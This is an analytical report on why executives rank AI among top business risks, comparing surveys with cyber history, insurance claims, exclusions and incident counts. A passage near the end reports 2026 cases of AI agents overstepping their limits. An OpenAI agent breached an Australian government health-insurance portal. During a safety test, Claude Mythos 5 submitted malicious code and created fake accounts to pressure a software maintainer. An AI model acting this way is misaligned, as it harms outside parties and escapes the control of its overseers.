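Successful warnings about AI may also be hard to judge. Walsh believes some AI developers are already slowing the release of models because of safety concerns. If they are, and serious harm does not follow, observers will again have to ask whether the danger was small or the precautions worked. Unlike with the year 2000 problem, they will have no fixed date on which to start asking.

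## Cyber risk: a slow rise with measurable losses

Cyber risk has no end date either, but there is more than a decade of attacks, insurance claims and survey answers to compare. Allianz's category, "cyber incidents", covers cyber crime, data breaches, computer failures and the fines that can follow. Only 1% of responses named it in the insurer's first barometer, in 2012 (Allianz, 2016). In the 2026 edition, 42% did, and it ranked first for the fifth year in a row.

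### Concern and claims, year by year

The original editions are more reliable for this history than Allianz's later summaries. In its article on the 2026 result, Allianz Commercial says cyber ranked eighth a decade earlier, but it ranked third in the 2016 edition and eighth in 2014. Allianz Commercial also calls 42% cyber's highest score ever, although Allianz (2022) reported 44%.

The table matches each Allianz edition with the year before its January publication, because the insurer surveys people late in the year. It also gives the Bank of England's second-half results and the number of cyber claims Allianz's corporate insurance arm received.

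| Year of answers | Allianz rank and share | Bank of England share, second half | Cyber claims at Allianz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15th, 6% | 1% | – |
| 2013 | 8th | 8% | – |
| 2014 | 5th, 17% | 10% | – |
| 2015 | 3rd, 28% | 46% | – |
| 2016 | 3rd, 30% | 34% | 77 |
| 2017 | 2nd, 40% | 57% | – |
| 2018 | 2nd, 37% | 66% | almost 500 |
| 2019 | 1st, 39% | 61% | 809 |
| 2020 | 3rd, 40% | no survey | over 1,100 |
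| 2021 | 1st, 44% | – | over 1,000 |
| 2022 | 1st, 34% | 74% | – |
| 2023 | 1st | 80% | up 30% on 2022 |
| 2024 | 1st | 80% | – |
| 2025 | 1st, 42% | 85% | about 300 in the first half |

Cyber's share and rank often moved separately. In the 2023 edition, its share fell ten points but it stayed first (Allianz, 2023). In the 2021 edition, its share rose one point but it dropped two places because business interruption and the pandemic overtook it. The ten-point fall came in late 2022, when inflation was a leading worry, and may be partly due to respondents choosing inflation instead of cyber.

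Part of the early rise may be due to a change in who answered Allianz's survey. Allianz (2013) questioned 529 of the group's own insurance experts. By 2016 the sample was over 800 risk managers and insurance experts, and by 2020 it was more than 2,700. But cyber risk also rose in the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey* (2015), which asked much the same kind of firm throughout. One firm in 76 cited it in the first half of 2013, and 31 in 68 did in September 2015.

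The Bank's series also contains a clear case of one risk displacing another. The share of respondents naming cyber risk fell from 48% to 34% in the second half of 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the European Union, although hackers had not become less dangerous. UK political risk reached 86%, and almost everyone who named it mentioned the vote (Bank of England, 2016). Six months later, cyber risk had risen to a record 51%.

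### What moved first

Concern rose before insurance claims did. By late 2015 more than a quarter of Allianz's respondents and nearly half of the Bank's named cyber risk, but Allianz received only 77 cyber claims in 2016. According to Allianz's *Cyber crime brings expensive losses for companies* (2020), cyber insurance was still relatively new at the time.

Claims lag partly because a company can claim only if it has bought a policy. The total can rise because there are more policies or because there are more claims per policy. Allianz (2022) attributes the increase between 2018 and 2020, when claims rose about 2.2-fold, to both more hacking and more companies buying cover. If the number of policies had doubled in that time, claims per policy would have risen by only about 10%.

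Well-publicised attacks did come before the concern. In late 2013 hackers stole data on about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. In autumn 2014 JPMorgan Chase disclosed a breach affecting 76 million households, and hackers published internal emails from Sony Pictures. Cyber's share at the Bank rose from 8% to 17% between the second half of 2013 and the first half of 2014, and from 10% to 30% between the second half of 2014 and the first half of 2015. Those dates fit a response to the attacks, the news coverage, or both.

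Most of the growth in measured losses came after 2015, when cyber was already third in the Allianz survey. Victims reported to the FBI about $1.1 billion of losses from internet crime that year and $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The FBI's total includes many frauds against individuals, so it is only a rough guide to what companies lost.

People usually cite two 2017 attacks as the turning point, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. Both spread on their own and locked computers around the world. NotPetya mainly targeted Ukraine but also crippled multinational companies. Cyber's share rose ten points in the next Allianz edition, though the attacks may not explain all of it. Companies were also preparing for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and Allianz Commercial cited the tougher data rules alongside fears of a "cyber hurricane".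 Two years earlier, cyber had gained 11 points without any attack on that scale. At the Bank, it rose only six points between the two halves of 2017.

The 2017 increase did not fade as managers' reactions to hurricanes did. Cyber's share in the Allianz survey stayed between 37% and 44% for the next four editions, probably because new attacks kept coming. AGCS (2022), the Allianz arm that then ran the survey, cites a count of 623 million attacks in 2021 using ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. That was double the 2020 figure and more than three times the 2019 figure, but cyber's share rose only from 39% to 44% over the same two years. By then, the share was a poor measure of how much the danger was growing, perhaps because most respondents who would ever name cyber already did.

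### Disclosure rules followed concern

In October 2011, US SEC staff advised companies that existing disclosure rules could require them to describe cyber risk, although none of the rules mentioned it. In February 2018 the Commission issued its own guidance, warning companies not to present an attack as hypothetical when one had already happened. In July 2023 it adopted binding rules that require companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

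None of these steps came just before a jump in the surveys. In the Bank's survey, cyber stayed between 1% and 3% for a year and a half after the 2011 guidance. Its share in the Allianz survey fell by three points in the edition after the 2018 guidance. Its share in the Bank's survey rose from 75% to 80% in the second half of 2023, a change small enough to be chance, and fell to 70% in the next round. This is a weak test, because many respondents to both surveys work outside the United States. Still, cyber had already led the Allianz ranking for two editions when the binding rules arrived, so the rules cannot have put it first.

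Law probably had more effect through fines. When cyber first topped Allianz's ranking, in January 2020, Allianz cited the £183 million that Britain's data regulator had provisionally fined British Airways under the GDPR. The regulator later cut the fine to £20 million. Allianz's cyber category includes fines and penalties, so respondents who feared regulators more than hackers would still have chosen it.

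### Scores built from company text

Surveys show how many people worry about cyber risk, but not whether those who worry are the ones at risk. Chris Florackis, Christodoulos Louca, Roni Michaely and Michael Weber tested this for company filings in *Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). They measured how closely the passages on cyber risk in US companies' annual reports resembled those of companies that hackers had attacked.

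One standard way to measure resemblance is *cosine similarity*. Each text becomes a list of word counts, a and b, and

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared counts. Suppose one text uses "breach" twice and "customer" once, and another uses "breach" once and "customer" twice. The similarity is (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. It would be 1 if the texts used the words in the same proportions and 0 if they shared none. A company's score is its average similarity to the texts of the attacked companies. Writing more does not raise the score unless the extra words are ones that attacked companies also used.

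Companies with higher scores were more likely to suffer an attack later, and scores were higher in information technology industries. Portfolios of high-scoring companies earned up to 8.3% a year more than others, but did badly in periods when cyber risk was high. The researchers interpret the extra return as investors' compensation for bearing that risk. This result is harder to interpret than the link between scores and later attacks because technology shares did well for much of the period, though the researchers adjusted returns for standard risk factors.

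In *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2021), Rustam Jamilov, Hélène Rey and Ahmed Tahoun counted how often cyber terms came up in the earnings calls of more than 13,000 companies in 85 countries between 2002 and 2021. Here too, companies whose calls mentioned the terms more often were more likely to suffer attacks. Options that protect investors against a fall in the share price cost more for these companies, so traders were also pricing the risk. The researchers roughly estimated that cyber risk costs over $200 billion a year worldwide.

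Companies' warnings about disease before Covid-19 were a much poorer guide to which industries would suffer. Cyberattacks are fairly frequent and usually hit one company at a time, so researchers could use a list of victims to learn what an exposed company's text looks like. A similar score for AI would need a large and varied set of companies with confirmed AI losses. The incident study by Allmendinger and colleagues is a start, but most of its specific warnings came from Tesla.

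Both cyber scores compare companies with each other. They are good evidence that managers knew something about their own exposure, but they cannot show whether cyber risk should have ranked above fire or recession.

### Cyber's rise beside AI's

In the Allianz survey, cyber took three editions to rise 22 points, from 6% to 28%, while AI rose 22 points in one. In the Bank's survey, cyber rose faster than AI. The table lines up the two risks from the last round before each began to rise, the first half of 2013 for cyber and the first half of 2023 for AI.

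| Half-years since the start | Cyberattack | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 7% |
| 2 | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 46% | 20% |
| 6 | 48% | 32% |

Over three years, cyber gained 47 points and AI gained 32. Both surveys limit the number of choices and repeatedly poll similar people, so AI's jump in the Allianz survey looks unusual partly because of the survey itself. Cyber also lost 14 points in its seventh round, which is a reason not to assume AI will keep rising.

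Firms were quicker to see cyber risk as their own problem than AI risk. Between late 2013 and late 2015, about two thirds of the firms that named cyber in the Bank's survey also put it among the three risks they would find hardest to manage. In AI's first six rounds, the proportion was about two fifths, well below the 60% that random ranking would give.

By the time cyber reached first place, insurers were selling cyber policies and could check the prices against their own losses. Allianz (2019) calculated from five years of the industry's claims that the average insured cyber loss was over €2 million, compared with almost €1.5 million for a fire or explosion. AI, by contrast, reached second place while it was outside the top 20 causes in claims data, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*.

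But AI in 2026 is more fairly compared with cyber in 2016 than with cyber in 2020. In 2016, cyber was third in the Allianz ranking and the insurer received 77 cyber claims. Claims rose more than tenfold over the next three years, so executives who looked only at claims in 2016 would have underrated cyber. AI may not follow the same course. Concern about the year 2000 problem also came before serious losses, and those losses never occurred.

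### Large claims fell, and cyber stayed first

Concern about cyber risk rose in 2025 while insured losses fell. Allianz received around 300 cyber claims in the first half of the year, about as many as a year earlier, but their average size fell by more than half and large claims became about 30% less frequent, according to its *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025). Allianz attributes this to better security at large companies. Yet in the autumn, large companies again ranked cyber first, ten points ahead of the next risk, the widest lead in the survey's history.

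Timing explains some of this. A ransomware attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September, after the period covered by the first-half figures and shortly before Allianz questioned its respondents. It affected more than 5,000 organisations in the company's supply and distribution chain and may have cost as much as £2.1 billion ($2.8 billion). US insurers collected $9.46 billion in cyber premiums that year, according to Beinsure's *US Cyber Insurance Market Grows as Large-Business Claim Severity Doubles* (2026). Six quiet months are weak evidence that the danger has fallen, because one attack can cost about 30% of what a large country's insurers collect in cyber premiums in a year.

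Other measures of claims did not fall. Beinsure, using US regulators' data, reports that the average claim from large American businesses doubled to $4.4 million in 2025. This could be consistent with Allianz's figures, because those cover its own customers worldwide for half a year and a few very large losses can double an average. Small firms may also have become easier targets than large ones. Intelligent Insurer's *SME cyber claims post their sharpest single-year jump in five years* reports that the insurer Chubb found this rise among small and mid-sized firms, though claims fell in most of Europe.

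Criminals also stole more data. Ransomware gangs listed 7,366 victims on their websites between April 2025 and March 2026, 3% fewer than the year before, but the volume of data taken by the ten groups that leaked the most nearly quadrupled, to 896 terabytes (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*). A company with good backups can recover locked files quickly, but they don't help with stolen customer records. At Allianz, claims involving data theft made up 40% of the value of large claims in the first half of 2025, up from 25% in 2024.

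A respondent could therefore have had good reasons to name cyber first in late 2025, even though insurers' losses were falling. Around 90% of those who named cyber expected to make a moderate or high investment in preventing it. If that spending is effective, claims should keep falling at those companies even while their executives continue to name cyber as a risk.

### Where cyber ends and AI begins

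Respondents don't seem to have relabelled their cyber worries as AI, since mentions of both rose. In the Bank's survey, the share citing cyber rose from 75% to 82% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the share citing AI rose from zero to 32%. In the latest round, 47 of the 57 firms named cyberattack and 18 named AI, so at least eight must have listed both among their five risks. In Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026*, 81% of 900 European heads of internal audit put cybersecurity in their top five and 47% put digital disruption and AI there, so at least 28% chose both.

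Fear of AI is more likely to help keep cyber on top. In the *Travelers Risk Index* survey of 1,202 American business insurance buyers (Hemenway, 2026), 58% worried about cyber risks and 55% about a cyber event involving AI. Allianz asked the respondents who chose cyber how much they would need to spend against cyber incidents "including increasing AI-driven threats", which puts AI-assisted attacks under cyber. Someone worried about convincing AI-written phishing emails could reasonably choose cyber, AI or both.

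Claims handlers have the same difficulty. Allianz assumes in *AI Risk* (2026) that criminals increasingly use AI for phishing and for writing malicious software, but says it often cannot verify this in a given case. Some of the losses that support cyber's first place may therefore also be AI losses, and neither the surveys nor the claims records yet show which ones.

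## AI rankings set against incidents, claims and use

Thousands of insurance claims support cyber's first place in the Allianz ranking, but AI's second place has no comparable support. In July 2026, six months after publishing the ranking, Allianz wrote that the number of clearly confirmed AI losses was still limited, and that on claims data alone AI would not be among the most significant causes of loss. In November, Allianz Commercial (2026) specified that AI was outside the top 20. Allianz sells insurance to companies and has little to gain from calling a risk small, so this admission is more credible than the warnings that came with it.

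### Why claims may miss AI losses

Allianz thinks its claims records understate AI's part in losses. Investigators often cannot tell whether an AI tool contributed to a bad business decision, and they cannot always verify its use in phishing. Staff may use public AI tools without approval, which leaves little for an investigator to find. Claims handlers also file AI losses under older headings, such as cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers sued over how they ran a company. Hinton reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI's role across these headings.

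Allianz Commercial now sorts AI losses into four types.

| Type of loss | How AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system's mistake causes the harm | A crash victim claimed that a truck's driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related | AI is a material factor, but the loss arises from management, law or another company | Shareholders sue over exaggerated statements about AI |
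| AI-accelerated | Criminals use AI to do more damage | The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after a faked video call deceived an employee |
| AI-dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the loss worse | An outage stopped a retailer's AI forecasting and warehouse systems, and staff working on paper picked the wrong products |

Dependency losses stretch the definition furthest, because AI did not cause the outage. If insurers adopt these categories, the number of AI claims will rise even without any change in AI, much as a broader survey category attracts more answers.

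Allianz Commercial also says that hidden and fast-multiplying losses explain why AI jumped from tenth to second. That could help explain why AI ranks higher than its claims would suggest, but not why it rose when it did, because AI losses were just as hard to identify in 2024, when AI was tenth. If a third of cyber losses turned out to involve AI, AI would move up the list of causes, but the total that insurers pay and the losses already recorded for companies would stay the same.

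The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) surveys companies about AI every year. In its latest survey, it also questioned insurance professionals, and a fifth of them said clients had suffered losses or made claims because of AI. Insurance paid in full in just over half of those cases, in part in 44%, and not at all in 3%.

Gallagher's finding that one in five professionals had seen a client loss is compatible with Allianz's calm claims records, because each professional deals with many companies. If each had 50 clients and losses struck those clients independently, a fifth of the professionals would see at least one loss even if the chance for each client were only 0.45%, or about one in 225. With ten clients each, the chance would be about one in 45.

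There is more evidence of criminal use of AI. According to FBI figures that Hinton cites, AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025. This is about 5% of the losses from all internet crime that victims reported in 2024, though victims can only report the use of AI if they recognise it.

The largest AI losses may not show up in claims data. In September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated (S&P Global). Its insurance did not fully cover the payment, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026). Allianz Commercial estimates that the AI cases it is tracking could cost the insurance industry around $100 million, a fifteenth of that payment. But Anthropic builds AI, and most of Allianz's respondents answer on behalf of industries that only use it.

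Lawsuits are easier to count than losses. Cornerstone Research's count of AI-related securities class actions doubled in 2024 but barely changed in 2025, rising from 15 to 16 in the same year that AI's share in the Allianz survey tripled. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, counted 22 in the first eight months of 2026. That is a sharp rise, though part of it may come from the two sources counting differently.

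### Exclusions and prices

An insurer that refuses to cover a risk, or charges more for it, has money at stake in its judgement of that risk. In 2025 ISO, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, filed three clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The widest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the clauses took effect in January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August, and no replacement cover in the regulated "admitted" market. Three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have also asked regulators to let them limit their liability for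 AI claims.

Most policies still do not explicitly cover or exclude AI. In a Gallagher survey, 35% of insurance professionals expected exclusions for AI risks and 40% expected new policies for them. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, argues that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

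Insurers have good reason to exclude even a risk that rarely causes losses, if the losses would come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per company. How far the average loss strays from that in a typical year is

variation = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where n is the number of companies, σ is the standard deviation of one company's loss (here about $99,500), and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' losses. If failures are independent, ρ is zero and the variation is about $1,000, so the insurer can set a price with confidence. If ρ is only 0.01, the variation is about $10,000, as large as the expected loss itself.

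AI losses could easily be correlated, because many companies use the same few models and data centres. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British financial firms reported in a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Insurance exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers fear a large, shared loss they cannot price, but they are weak evidence of how often AI causes harm.

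The timing of the exclusions also limits what they can explain, because they took effect after Allianz had collected its answers. However, its respondents included underwriters and brokers, who could have known about the filings before then.

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurers' research body, surveyed companies and found that over 90% wanted cover for AI risks. More than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But people promise money in surveys more readily than they spend it, and the association's members would benefit from the demand. Prices would be better evidence, but the market for explicit AI cover is too young to supply many.

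### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database publicly collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tracker that classifies these entries recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that depends on journalists even more directly, because its software finds incidents by searching news articles.

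Such counts combine three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × chance that a harm gets reported

The number of incidents in MIT's tracker rose by a factor of 1.48 between 2024 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of companies in Gallagher's survey that had AI working in at least part of the business rose from 45% to 63%, a factor of 1.4. If the number of uses grew at that rate, harm per use and reporting together grew by only about 5%, and AI became more widespread without becoming noticeably more dangerous per use. But if companies also used AI more intensively, harm per use or reporting must have fallen. And if editors became more interested in AI stories, the count could have risen by half while the number of harms stayed the same.

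The news account also predicts that last pattern, so a rising count cannot distinguish it from the hazard account. The most serious incidents are a better guide, because they are almost certain to be reported however much attention the press gives AI. Gallagher, using the MIT tracker, reports that incidents with direct losses above $1 million have increased steadily since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is the best evidence in the incident data that the hazard has grown. But criminals were responsible for the overwhelming majority of those incidents, and an executive worried about them could have chosen cyber incidents or fraud from Allianz's list instead of AI.

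The next table compares the main measures of losses, incidents and use with AI's citation share.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz respondents naming AI | 10% (2025 edition) | 32% (2026 edition) | 3.2 times |
| Incidents in MIT's tracker | 307 (2024) | 453 (2025) | 1.5 times |
| Companies with AI in operation (Gallagher) | 45% (previous survey) | 63% (end of 2025) | 1.4 times |
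| US securities class actions over AI | 15 (2024) | 16 (2025) | 1.1 times |

The share of respondents who ranked AI among their top three risks grew much faster than AI incidents, claims or use, but that share need not rise in proportion to the danger. A manager who ranked AI fourth in 2024 would not have been counted in it, and a small increase in concern would have been enough to move AI into that manager's top three.

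### How much companies use AI

A company that doesn't use AI can still be harmed by other people's use of it, but a company that uses AI has more ways to lose money. Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that 16% of British firms had adopted AI in early 2025, and 21% in finance and real estate. Gallagher's 63% comes from a sample of more than 1,200 businesses around the world, which are probably larger on average than the British firms. British adoption rates were more than twice as high among larger firms as among smaller ones.

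The surveys of British finance cover the longest period. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The figure was 86% in the 2026 survey of 196 firms, but DIGIT notes that the regulators warn against direct comparisons because the respondents and questions changed.

In late 2022, more than half of these firms already used AI, but none of the 65 firms answering the Bank's separate survey of systemic risks named it as a risk. By early 2026, use had risen by about half, and 18 of 57 firms named it. The spread of AI to more firms therefore doesn't explain the growth in concern well. Changes in the kind of AI they use could explain it better. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, made up 17% of firms' reported uses. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of their systems.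 The shift is large, although the two categories overlap and are not identical.

Firms have also begun to deploy *agents*, AI systems that can carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% let them act with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as making payments or executing trades. Firms are therefore much less exposed to AI's mistakes than one would expect from the 80% deployment rate.

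### What had happened by the time each group answered

The most alarming AI incidents so far involved agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data, and nobody told the government until September, according to the magazine Information Age. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

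| Date | Survey answers | AI events |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | AXA's experts rank AI fourth | – |
| September 2025 | – | Anthropic agrees to pay $1.5 billion to authors |
| October–November 2025 | Allianz: AI second, with 32% | – |
| January 2026 | – | Standard AI exclusions take effect in the United States |
| Until 16 February 2026 | Bank of England: 32% of firms name AI | – |
| May–June 2026 | AXA's experts rank AI first, if Ipsos kept its 2025 dates | Most of the agent cases that OpenAI published |
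| July 2026 | – | Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project during a test |
| September–October 2026 | New York Fed: 87% of contacts name AI | The Australian government learns of the June breach |

None of the agent incidents can have influenced the Allianz or Bank of England answers, and they probably did not cause AI's rise among AXA's experts. If Ipsos questioned those experts in May and June, as it did in 2025, the Australian breach was still secret and the British test had not taken place. A later survey could have reflected some of the news, but AXA's summary gives no dates. The incidents could have contributed to the jump from 50% to 87% among the New York Fed's contacts, whose worries in autumn 2026 included AI-driven cyberattacks. The first Allianz survey they could affect is the edition due in January 2027.

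The big rise in the Allianz survey therefore came before the most dramatic incidents and the 2026 increase in securities suits. This counts against the simplest version of the hazard account, in which executives react to harm they have seen, though they may have correctly expected future harm.

### The three accounts by industry, country and company size

AI ranks in the top five risks in almost every industry in Allianz's survey. This fits the explanation that news drives the rankings, but it fits the explanation that actual hazard drives them only if AI spread through all those industries at once. In the Geneva Association's results, by contrast, demand for AI cover was particularly strong in technology and finance, among medium-sized and large companies, and in regions where more companies use generative AI. Exposure seems to matter more to whether companies want to buy cover than to whether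 they name AI as a risk. But companies in technology and finance may also be more used to buying specialist insurance, and Allianz's industry ranks can hide differences in concern, since AI could rank fourth in two industries with 20% of respondents naming it in one and 40% in the other.

Results by country are hard to reconcile with any of the accounts. AI ranked first in Australia, Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Greece, Hungary and Mexico (Allianz Commercial). The four countries outside the European Union had no general AI law in force at the time, so domestic regulation cannot explain their rankings. Within the Union, AI ranked as low as eighth, in France, and shared law cannot easily explain that spread. The hazard account also fits poorly. In the United States, lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises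 Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), yet AI ranked only fourth there.

Other risks explain some of the differences between countries. Changes in legislation, a category that includes tariffs, ranked first in Canada and third in the United States during a year of trade disputes, and AI ranked fourth in both. Without the tariffs, AI might have ranked higher in both countries even if the same number of people had named it. News coverage could explain the remaining differences if the press in Mexico and Greece wrote more about AI's dangers than the press in France, but checking this would require article counts for each country.

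If exposure to AI drives concern, large companies should rank it higher than small ones. The same should be true if regulation drives concern, because large companies usually have more legal staff and more cross-border business. But AI was in the top three for companies of every size, as we would expect if news coverage drives concern. This evidence isn't decisive, because Allianz counts companies with revenue of up to $100 million as "smaller", and many of them may use AI as much as larger ones. Some of the answers about them may also come from brokers and insurance staff who deal with companies of every size.

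The reasons respondents gave do not show which account is correct. Allianz Commercial groups them into operational failures, legal liability, and damage to reputation, including from misinformation. The hazard account predicts the first group, the regulation account the second, and the news account perhaps the third. But the examples printed beside "Artificial intelligence" on the questionnaire were almost the same (implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation), so respondents may have repeated the examples they were shown.

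Some respondents may also have moved existing worries to the AI category. The share naming loss of reputation fell from 7% to 4%, and the share naming theft, fraud and corruption fell from 7% to 5%, although AI was making fraud easier. If everyone who dropped those risks chose AI instead, these five points could account for up to about a quarter of AI's 22-point rise. Those risks might have lost share for other reasons, and each respondent could choose only three risks.

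Of the respondents asked about AI's effects, 44% thought it did more good than harm and 19% thought the reverse. Allianz Commercial apparently put this question only to people who had named AI as a top-three risk. It had 1,084 respondents, or 32% of the sample, which is also the share that named AI. The follow-up questions about cyber incidents and business interruption had 1,395 and 970 respondents, matching the 42% and 29% who named those risks. If only people who had named AI answered, then even those who ranked it as a top risk leaned towards seeing it as beneficial, which is stronger evidence against a general dislike of AI than the same result from the whole sample would be.

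None of the three accounts easily explains the timing. Between 2021 and 2025, Allianz's category for new technologies moved only between tenth and fourteenth place, despite the publicity that followed ChatGPT's release. The hazard account would explain the sudden change if companies moved AI from trials into daily work in 2025. Gallagher's rise from 45% to 63% supports this, but Allianz Commercial writes that most companies are still experimenting and only a few have begun to use AI on a large scale. The regulation account fits the start of two stages of the AI Act in 2025. The news account would explain the change only if the tone of coverage had also changed. Allianz Commercial also renamed the category that year, which could have increased the effect of any of these causes.

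### Worrying before the losses arrive

Allianz defends its respondents by arguing that losses lag behind adoption. A company must install a system, the system must fail, someone must notice, and a court or an insurer must decide who pays, which can take years. A small error rate can also matter at scale. A system that makes a costly mistake in one case out of 10,000 will make about one in a trial of 10,000 cases and about 500 when the company uses it for five million. Executives who know their companies' plans for AI would be right to worry before any claim appears.

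Some evidence supports the view that the rankings anticipate future harm. In the 2026 survey of British finance, 57% of firms rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years, so many respondents distinguish between present and future danger. Securities suits over AI rose after the Allianz survey, as would be expected if respondents had foreseen the risk. Cyber claims also rose tenfold after cyber had already reached third place. Because AI losses could be correlated, a few years without large losses would be weak evidence of safety, just as a few years without a pandemic were.

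But the argument from lag would justify almost any rise in concern about a new technology, including the alarm over the year 2000. It can be tested only if it includes a date or an amount. Allianz asks which risks are most important for the year ahead, and as of November 2026, AI was not in the top 20 in its own claims records for that year. This counts against anyone who expected large insured losses within months, but it does not refute respondents who meant that their companies had to prepare in 2026 for losses in 2028.

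Whether executives worry about AI because they foresee harm or because they read about it, AI should rise in the rankings before losses increase, and in many industries at once. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much AI each respondent's company uses. The Bank of England is well placed to find out because it asks financial firms which risks they fear and, in a separate survey with the FCA, how they use AI. If firms that let AI make important decisions name it as a risk more often than similar firms that hardly use it, foresight would be the better explanation. If both groups name it equally often, the concern probably comes from something they share, such as the news. The Bank would have to leave out answers about AI share prices, since a fall in the market would hurt a firm whether or not it used AI.

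## Rankings as forecasts

If executives name AI because they foresee harm, each year's ranking contains a prediction that should be possible to check. Weather services routinely check their forecasts by, for example, counting how often it rained on the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Risk rankings are harder to check because organisers rarely ask for predictions that definite.

### What makes a forecast checkable

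A checkable forecast names an event precisely enough for two strangers to agree on whether it happened, sets a date and gives a probability. Someone can then score it. The most common rule is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, so measuring accuracy requires averaging over many forecasts.

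Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a risk manager privately thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious AI failure next year. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 60% to get the board's attention gives 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. Respondents to a risk ranking face no such penalty for naming a fashionable risk.

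The World Economic Forum says in *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) that the report "does not offer predictions", but one of its questions comes close to asking for one. Respondents had to select the one risk most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026. The question specifies a year but leaves "material crisis" undefined, and the share of respondents who chose a risk is not the probability of that risk causing a crisis. If every respondent thought a trade conflict had a 21% chance of causing a crisis and a war had a 20% chance, all of them would choose the trade conflict and none would choose war.

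In the actual survey, 18% chose "geoeconomic confrontation", 14% chose armed conflict between states and 4% chose AI. War broke out in the Middle East five months after the survey closed. That may support the 14%, depending on what "material" means, though some of them may have been thinking of wars already under way. Asked for their general outlook, half of respondents expected a "turbulent" or "stormy" two years. The Forum defines these words as levels of risk, such as an "elevated risk of global catastrophes", so two uneventful years would not prove them wrong.

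Allianz asks respondents to name the most important risks, but not to estimate the probability of a loss or the amount of money involved. Importance combines the likelihood and size of a loss, and respondents can weigh these differently.

### Testing a ranking anyway

A ranking can still be compared with what happened next. One method is *rank correlation*, which measures how closely the order of risks in one year matches the order of losses in the following year:

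ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of risks and d is the difference between a risk's two positions. The result is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Risk | Place in the ranking | Place by next year's losses | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| AI | 2 | 5 | 9 |
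| Business interruption | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Natural catastrophes | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Fire | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. With only five risks, chance alone would put ρ at least that far from zero about one time in three, so this result is weak evidence that the ranking is bad. A fair test needs 20 or more risks, or several years of data. It also needs a benchmark, because fires and storms cause large losses almost every year. A ranking is useful as a forecast only if it beats a copy of last year's list of losses.

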